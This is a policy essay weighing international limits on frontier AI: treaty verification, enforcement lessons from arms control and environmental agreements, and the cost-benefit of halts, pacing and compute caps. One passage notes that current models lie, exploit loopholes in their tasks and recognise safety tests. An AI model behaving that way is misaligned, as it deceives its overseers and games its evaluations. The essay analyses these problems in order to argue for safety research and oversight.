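A dangerous model is hard to contain once it has been trained, because running it takes far less equipment than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone with a few could run a copy. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Bombing a data centre during training might prevent a dangerous model from being built, but a month later it might destroy only one copy.

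Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help build a catastrophic successor. Some existing models may be close to meeting that definition, since METR could not rule out that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Like Scher, Barnett advises governments to act early, because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it.

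Barnett is fairly optimistic about enforcement because he expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish a violation. That is plausible for sanctions, sabotage and perhaps force. But Gan finds that the threat to resume development becomes less believable as leaders become more afraid of a race. An agreement between very worried governments would therefore need a way to punish cheating other than resuming development.

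Barnett makes five recommendations, none of which requires governments to halt AI now:

- Track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip manufacturing in a few countries by restricting exports of the equipment.
- Pay for research into ways of monitoring what chips are doing, and make them robust against attacks by governments.
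- Require companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, protect whistleblowers, and possibly place permanent inspectors in their offices.
- Begin US–China diplomacy, in which the two countries could tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their internal models have become.

Barnett calls the cost of these measures relatively small. That seems right for reporting and diplomacy, but keeping chip manufacturing concentrated would be harder, because further restrictions would give China more reason to build its own supply chain. Keeping chips in a few large data centres would make them easier to inspect but also easier to attack, so a government that feared sabotage might prefer to spread them out.

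If Gan's model is even roughly right, research into monitoring could also help an agreement last longer. Halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months in the example, more than any other change. Governments could start that research before they had agreed on anything.

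## What do earlier arms control and environmental treaties show?

An agreement on AI would face two problems that governments have met before. Each country must be able to check on the others without learning how to attack or overtake them, and each must gain more by joining than by staying out. Arms control treaties provide the best evidence on the first problem, and environmental treaties on the second.

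### Why is arms control so rare?

If two rivals cut their forces equally, their relative strength stays the same and both save money. Yet governments have seldom agreed to do so. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They argue that states refuse because such inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

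In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. In each period, a secret programme costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding, which would leave the cheater better off by G than if the deal had collapsed. If the cheating comes to light, the cheater loses S, the reward for keeping the agreement. A finished weapon always comes to light, and inspectors discover an unfinished programme with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if:

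(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The table uses invented values, with S at 2 and k at 0.2, to show how often inspectors would have to catch a cheater.

| Chance that the programme succeeds (λ) | Gain from success (G) | Detection rate needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 33% |
| 20% | 10 | 88% |
| 10% | 20 | 89% |

A state that broke an AI agreement could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so inspections would need a high chance of detecting violations. But if inspectors learned enough for their own government to win a war or an arms race, that government would have reason to break the deal. An agreement is possible only if inspections can deter one side from cheating without giving the other a reason to attack. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

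Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government that turned inspectors away from a data centre might likewise be protecting military secrets rather than hiding a training run.

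Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could easily see it, and the naval limits held until the mid-1930s. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air power would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have found out how low its stocks of war material were.

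Large data centres are like battleships in this respect, while AI research is more like aircraft production. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have greatly disrupted civilian life. A low compute cap would involve a similar trade-off, because it would forbid a lot of harmless training that inspectors can't easily tell from dangerous training.

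The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they come from only three settings, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Still, the problem of inspections revealing secrets is probably worse for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector who learns a missile's location can help destroy it, but one who learns a training method can help their own country build a stronger model.

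### How did the superpowers inspect each other's missiles?

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their missile forces. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos reliably, and the two countries froze the number of their long-range missile launchers in the SALT I agreement, which needed no inspectors.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did need inspections, because it banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later suggested closely monitoring a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders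 also came to think that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It is encouraging that such hostile rivals accepted inspectors, which they did once the inspectors had a narrow question to answer and a device that revealed only the answer.

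*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons they emitted, and notes that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will do harm. An agreement based on dangerous capabilities would therefore be hard to verify in this way. A limit on how much compute a data centre uses is much closer to something an instrument could check.

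### What happens with and without inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

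The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is a warning for any ban on AI research, which would also have to cover small laboratories doing work with legitimate uses. Scher expects whistleblowers to be among the best safeguards against secret AI projects, but the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for about 15 years despite its size. Rewards and asylum might have brought defectors forward sooner. Governments tried to add inspections to the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

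The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows that inspectors can work inside a civilian industry. States must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities, and states have verifiably destroyed most of them. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors also normally make around 240 visits a year to commercial plants, and the strictest tier of rules applies to chemicals with few peaceful uses. An AI agreement could copy these tiers, but they would suit AI less well because the most capable general-purpose models are also among the most useful.

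The convention has done much worse with weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further attacks with chlorine and sarin. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, yet according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none ever has. MIRI's draft also relies on challenge inspections. Governments that have never demanded one over nerve gas may rarely do so over AI, unless the United States and China make these inspections routine.

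A 1998 American law made private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and colleagues cite the law as a precedent for regulating AI companies under a treaty. But it also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress attached that exception to an AI treaty, China would have little reason to trust inspections of American data centres.

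### Will countries give up a technology that others keep?

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by then could keep them but promised to pursue disarmament. In exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

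In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but many countries also went without nuclear weapons because they relied on American protection.

In 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 inspection visits and other field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 still had an old form of agreement for states with little nuclear material, which gives inspectors too little information to draw a conclusion. The worst failures have been in countries that hid whole programmes. Iraq came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors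 later found traces of undeclared work in Iran. After military attacks on Iranian sites in June 2025, the IAEA had by November resumed inspections at many of the undamaged sites, but not at the damaged ones.

Inspectors under the NPT mostly keep track of nuclear material. The IAEA reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium within one month. It defines that quantity as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Inspectors can weigh the material at a plant and check whether any is missing. They could count AI chips in a similar way, but this wouldn't work for models, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

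The bargain would also be harder to repeat. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so a country can have nuclear electricity without being close to having a bomb. A frontier AI model can't be divided so easily into a peaceful part and a dangerous one. Countries that gave up building frontier AI would need reliable access to other countries' models, or a share of the profits.

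They might resent the arrangement even then. The NPT's members hold review meetings every five years or so, and the 2026 meeting ended in deadlock, as those of 2015 and 2022 had (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The immediate cause was Iran, but Khotcholava (2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*) finds that members are still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty has remained in force throughout, so an unequal bargain can last a long time if most countries still prefer it to the alternative.

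### How can a treaty enforce itself?

There is no world government to make countries keep their promises, so a treaty has to make keeping them worthwhile. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) sets three tests. Countries must want to join, they must want to comply once they have joined, and the treaty must require them to change their behaviour substantially. A treaty can easily pass the first two tests if it requires nothing of its members. The non-binding Bletchley declaration on AI, for example, attracted both the United States and China.

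The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, failed all three. The United States did not ratify it, and by 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one. Barrett objects that the offender had to punish itself. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, because the United States and China could each veto a finding that it had cheated.

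Trade rules work better because the injured party punishes the violator. After the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the American tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. This is a reason for parties to an AI agreement to prepare milder responses to a breach, such as withholding chips, in addition to threatening to resume the race.

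The Montreal Protocol of 1987 passes all three of Barrett's tests. It began with 24 countries, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the mid-1990s, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. Members could not trade these chemicals with non-members. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank until staying out made little sense, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India resisted at first because it planned to expand its CFC industry. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

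Members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because production would have moved abroad without a ban, so members would have gained by imposing it. Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They discovered this from air samples, without inspecting a factory, but air samples would not reveal a secret training run.

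MIRI's plan to deny chips to countries outside the proposed coalition closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. It could work for the same reason, because members that accept limits would want to stop AI companies from moving to countries without any. But a threat to withhold chips would do little to bring in the United States or China, the two countries the agreement would need most.

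The Montreal Protocol also had unusually favourable conditions. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements, and switching was fairly cheap. AI companies have no equally profitable substitute for frontier models, and their industry is far larger than the CFC industry was.

### Does a shared fear of catastrophe help?

Fear might keep every country from crossing the threshold for disaster if they all knew exactly where it was. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) explains this with an experiment by Manfred Milinski and others. In each group, six players received €40 each and could pay into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it. The players couldn't communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

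Barrett calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem. If all six players sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one drops out, the other five can reduce their payments to €84 in total, keeping €23.20 each, and leave the dropout to add the missing €36. Paying that leaves the dropout with €4, the same as the average result of paying nothing and having a 10% chance of keeping €40. Because a player keeps €20 by staying in and only €4 by leaving, nobody wants to leave and the treaty needs no other punishment.

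This works only if the players know the target. If they don't, contributing slightly less only slightly increases the risk, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. The laboratory experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before groups reliably act together. Nobody can say nearly that precisely how much compute, or what capability, would make an AI system uncontrollable. Barrett's model also leaves out what a country might hope to gain by developing AI further than its rivals, so cooperation on AI is probably harder than the model implies.

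A limit on frontier AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because only two countries lead in the field. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds that treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem, because each can leave the work to the others. If either of the two leading AI countries broke a limit, the other would know who was responsible and could respond directly, as the European Union did over steel.

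### How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many criticise the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies dominate AI research, and the technology changes faster than institutions do. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid.

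The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study that Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI limit that froze the American lead could look much the same to China. According to that study, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop weapons from spreading. The United States and China may already share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from other countries and criminals, even if they can't agree on limits for themselves.

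AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because the supply chain for AI chips is far more concentrated than uranium mining, which takes place in more than a dozen countries. Hatz cites an analysis by Mauricio Baker, who concludes that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms control, if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare in advance. But hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and governments can't use chip controls to take back a model that someone has already copied.

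Preparation may take too long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has serious gaps. The Montreal Protocol came just over two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, but it didn't require rival armies to open their facilities.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how dangerous leaders believe they are. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Leaders knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and many officials doubt that it will. A serious accident might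 change their minds, but fear alone would not be enough to produce an agreement. Governments discussed radical plans for international control of nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1951 but adopted none of them.

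## When would each kind of limit be worth its cost to the world?

Even a limit that every country obeyed could cost the world more than it saved, because advanced AI might also cure diseases and raise incomes. A limit is worth having if:

(chance that it holds) × (cut in catastrophe risk) × (loss avoided) > cost of delay + cost of compliance + any new risks it creates

A limit holds if the parties comply for long enough to get its benefit. If the limit lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, the cut in risk is 5 percentage points. The loss avoided is whatever the catastrophe would destroy. Delay harms people by making them wait for the benefits of advanced AI. Compliance costs include inspectors, idle chips and lost sales. The new risks include secret projects and governments abusing their inspection powers.

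A strict limit should also pass this test when compared with milder limits. If testing alone would cut the risk by 4 points and a halt would cut it by 6, the extra 2 points have to justify the much greater losses from a halt.

### A worked example for people now alive

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that without one, advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 170,000 people die each day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of people now alive. A testing rule that delayed advanced AI by one month would therefore mean about 5 million more deaths, or about 0.06% of the lives at stake. A ten-year halt would mean about 620 million more deaths, or about 7.5%.

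Leaving aside compliance and new risks, a limit that is certain to hold is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least as many percentage points as the percentage of lives lost because of it. If the limit has only a 50% chance of holding, the required cut doubles.

| Delay | Share of lives it costs | Risk cut needed if the limit is certain to hold | Risk cut needed with a 50% chance of holding |
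|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.06% | 0.06 points | 0.13 points |
| Two years | 1.5% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Five years | 3.75% | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| Ten years | 7.5% | 7.5 points | 15 points |

The last column assumes that the full delay occurs even if the limit fails, for example because a country cheats near the end. A halt that collapsed in its first month would cause far less delay.

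The simple test is too strict when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk started at 50%, a ten-year halt that held would need to cut it by only about 4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

The example also exaggerates the medical harm of waiting. New treatments take time to test and distribute, and AI might not prevent deaths from accidents or war. If it prevented only a third of deaths, a ten-year halt would lose 2.5% of the lives at stake. But the example also leaves out everyone not yet born and every other benefit of AI, such as less illness and poverty or better protection against other disasters.

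The cost of complying with a limit probably matters less than the cost of delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Suppose a limit cost every American 1% of that output, about $850 a year, for ten years. Reducing each person's risk of death by less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify that cost.

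Governments have accepted larger costs to reduce smaller risks. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Nobody can measure this risk from past cases, so every estimate is a judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Scher and colleagues quote higher estimates from Amodei and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

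Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk for a country that races to superintelligence. They base this partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 15% figure is reasonable for a model, but it isn't a measurement, because converting those shares of researchers into a single probability requires further assumptions.

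| Source of the estimate | Risk | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1% | Extinction within about a decade, if nobody spends anything to prevent it |
| Median in the researcher survey | 5% or 10% | Existential risk from AI |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% | Catastrophe if a country races to superintelligence |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
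| AI Futures Project | 75% | Catastrophe during unrestrained development |

These figures disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different events over different periods, but they still differ enough to change the answer. At Jones's 1%, no ten-year halt could pass the test for people now alive, because it would lose 7.5% of lives to remove a 1% risk. At 10%, a halt that was certain to hold would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the risk to pass.

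A high total risk also doesn't justify a limit by itself. If catastrophe were almost certain whatever governments did, a limit would do little for people alive today except delay it.

### What if future generations count?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that if we consider everyone who might ever live, avoiding extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. He calculated that if humanity could settle other star systems, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely.

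By this reasoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. A ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, whereas in the example for people now alive it would have to cut the risk by 7.5 points.

The argument assumes that possible future people count as much as existing ones, however distant their time, and that their lives would be worth living. Someone who gives future generations even a small fraction of that weight would still put safety well ahead of speed.

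But a limit on AI doesn't necessarily make the world safer. Bostrom defines existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, which could mean a global dictatorship or a ban that never ended. If a halt raised the risk of such an outcome by more than it lowered the risk from AI, Bostrom's argument would count against the halt.

A delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove, such as engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined. Suppose the other dangers carried a risk of 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end them. A ten-year halt would then reduce total risk only if it cut the risk from AI by more than one percentage point.

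### How long should people now alive be willing to wait?

Bostrom's 2026 paper sets future generations aside and reaches a much less cautious conclusion. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

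These figures compare launching now with never launching. They say little about a temporary limit, which would let people have superintelligence later and more safely. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch. Waiting is worthwhile while a year of safety research saves more people than would die during that year. If research reduces the risk at a steady rate r, people should launch once the risk falls to:

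(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and m₁ is the rate after it, about 0.07%. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today are far from old, and only about 0.75% of them die each year. If research lowers the risk by 10% of its current level each year, Bostrom's death rate implies launching when the risk falls to about 19%, while the actual death rate implies waiting until it falls to 6%.

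The table compares delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the results of the same formula at a death rate of 0.75%.

| Risk at the start | Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay, as Bostrom calculates it | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
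| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column somewhat overstates the longest delays, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, Bostrom's framework seems to support much longer waits than his headline results suggest, at least when safety research makes slow but steady progress.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, and he adjusts some of his calculations for this. Some critics reject the framework altogether. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that adding up years of life leaves out other things people care about, such as their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he was examining only one part of a wider moral view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for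 acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, would gain more than most people from faster medical progress, but fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's answer depends heavily on AI extending people's lives. If AI only made them richer, they should accept much less risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when people first use it.

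The highest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount. If γ is 2 or more, extra income can improve their lives only up to a limit, however rich they become.

The middle columns come from the working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. The last column applies that paper's assumptions to a ten-year delay in faster growth, with no change in the death rate.

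| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate | Risk cut that would justify a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.8 points |

Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. But like Bostrom's 97%, the risks in the middle columns apply when the alternative is to do without AI forever. A delay loses much less, so a fairly small reduction in risk can justify it.

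Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that pausing was sometimes the best choice. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

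### Could a limit do more harm than good?

Chips could accumulate during a pause, and companies could use them all at once when it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. Under these assumptions, companies would have four times as much computing power after a one-year pause and could advance twice as fast. Bostrom warns that a sudden burst of progress could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would not have had time to adapt to weaker systems first.

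Governments could prevent the burst by continuing to restrict how companies used the chips. In Gan's model, a company normally spends half its computing power on making models more capable. After a one-year pause, it could follow its original schedule a year late using only an eighth of its computing power, or about a thirty-second after a two-year pause if it followed the schedule two years late. The rest could go to customers and safety research. The accumulated chips could therefore make the period after a pause safer, but only if governments could still enforce a restriction then. Companies might buy fewer chips during a pause than Gan assumes, however, because they would need them only to run and improve permitted models.

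A limit could also move development to less careful people in countries that did not accept it. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push work into military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

The best reply is an agreement that includes the main rival and covers military projects, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. A country acting alone could end its limit before rivals catch up, but Gan finds that some national rules raise the global risk even then. Neither precaution would fully solve the problem for a long halt, because the governments most willing to cheat would be the ones still making progress.

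Enforcing a strict limit could concentrate power. Bostrom fears that a worldwide system of control might become totalitarian, or that a short moratorium might become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. MIRI defends its draft agreement by arguing that a race could concentrate power even more. That argument is weaker if governments could choose testing or pacing instead of a strict limit.

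The loss of medical and economic gains is harder to avoid, and it would fall most heavily on people who are old, ill or poor. MIRI's draft would reduce the loss by letting people use existing models and train specialised medical systems, but those may achieve much less than a superintelligence would.

Gan estimates what customers would lose if a company paused development to spend all its computing power on safety research. If that research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, 7.5 months of it would deprive customers of 4.1% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. If it is barely productive enough for the company to meet both its safety target and its deadline, they would lose 13%, including all the value from the first two years. Few companies could survive that without help, so a gradual reduction in capability research seems more realistic.

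### Does safety research need stronger models?

The time a halt gives researchers is valuable only if they can use it to make later systems safer. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He assumes the risk would fall at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or 10% after that.

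If AGI already existed and carried a 20% risk, the best pause, according to Bostrom, would last about 16 months. If AGI were five years away and safety research was progressing by only 5% a year, he would speed up development enough to launch 3.7 years earlier than planned, even after a similar pause. His summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing AGI quickly and then pausing before launching it.

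Recent experience partly supports Bostrom. Researchers could hardly have studied how models recognise safety tests, or break into real computer systems, before models could do those things. Amodei, who thought the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful, now thinks current models make safety research far more productive.

Scher and colleagues disagree that researchers should wait for stronger systems. They point out that existing models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and that users can trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Nobody can explain with certainty why a model makes a particular choice. Researchers could work on all of these problems during a halt. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, which would make building them for study too dangerous.

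The unsolved problems in existing models are good evidence that researchers have plenty to do without new models. But it is unclear whether solutions that work on today's models would also work on a superintelligence. Bostrom also assumes a windfall from studying an AGI, which would help only if people could safely contain the AGI while they studied it. The two views are partly compatible. A halt now would give researchers much better models to study than a halt in 2023 would have, but waiting for even better ones would mean accepting more danger.

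Gan calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown. In one simulated case, the research must halve the danger almost six times before a company can safely operate the final model. Even if the company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, the work would take almost three years, which is longer than the deadline for staying ahead of a rival.

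The table shows how much a halt would cut the risk if research lowered it steadily. To be worthwhile for people now alive, a two-year halt that was certain to hold would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 points, and a ten-year halt by about 7.5.

| Risk at the start | Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Cut after two years | Cut after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |
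| 10% | 10% | 1.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 20% | 2% | 0.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 20% | 10% | 3.8 points | 13 points |
| 50% | 2% | 2.0 points | 9.1 points |

For people now alive, a two-year halt is justified if the risk is 10% and research without stronger models cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. A ten-year halt is not, because the research removes less risk each year as the remaining risk falls. If the research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, neither halt is justified, even at a 20% risk.

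### What conditions favour each limit?

Mandatory testing is the easiest limit to justify. A one-month delay would be worthwhile if it had even a one in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The delays would add up if every new model had to wait, but ten of them would still total less than a year. Testing is most useful when the danger varies between models, examiners can detect at least some of it, and governments will act on a bad result. In all eight of Bostrom's simulated scenarios, tests improved the expected outcome, sometimes by showing that people could safely launch sooner.

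Pacing is more attractive when stronger models help safety research but arrive too quickly for researchers to learn from them. An extra year would mean losing about 0.75% of the lives at stake among people now alive, so it must cut the risk by at least that much to be worthwhile. The slowdown must also either leave careful developers ahead or cover their rivals. If safety research is making almost no progress, slowing down mainly postpones the danger.

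A compute cap makes sense if danger depends mostly on large training runs and inspectors can find those runs more reliably than they can test models or monitor how companies use them. How much benefit the world loses depends on where governments set the cap and how long it lasts. A cap just above today's largest runs would preserve nearly all the benefits of current AI, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent many improvements to ordinary products. Governments would need stronger evidence that models below today's frontier could become dangerous to justify the lower cap.

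A halt is justified only if the risk from AI is high, research on existing models is productive, and there is a good chance that the parties will comply. For people now alive, a ten-year halt with a 50% chance of holding could not be justified at a 10% risk, even if a halt that held would remove the danger completely. It could be justified if the risk were much higher, or if AI's medical benefits would arrive slowly even without a halt. People who give great weight to future generations could accept a much longer halt for a much smaller reduction in risk, as long as they were confident that the halt would eventually end and would not leave the world under permanent authoritarian control.

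## What have governments agreed so far, and would the United States and China accept more?

A limit that would be good for the world still has to suit the governments that would sign it. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit its development.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in 2026?

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

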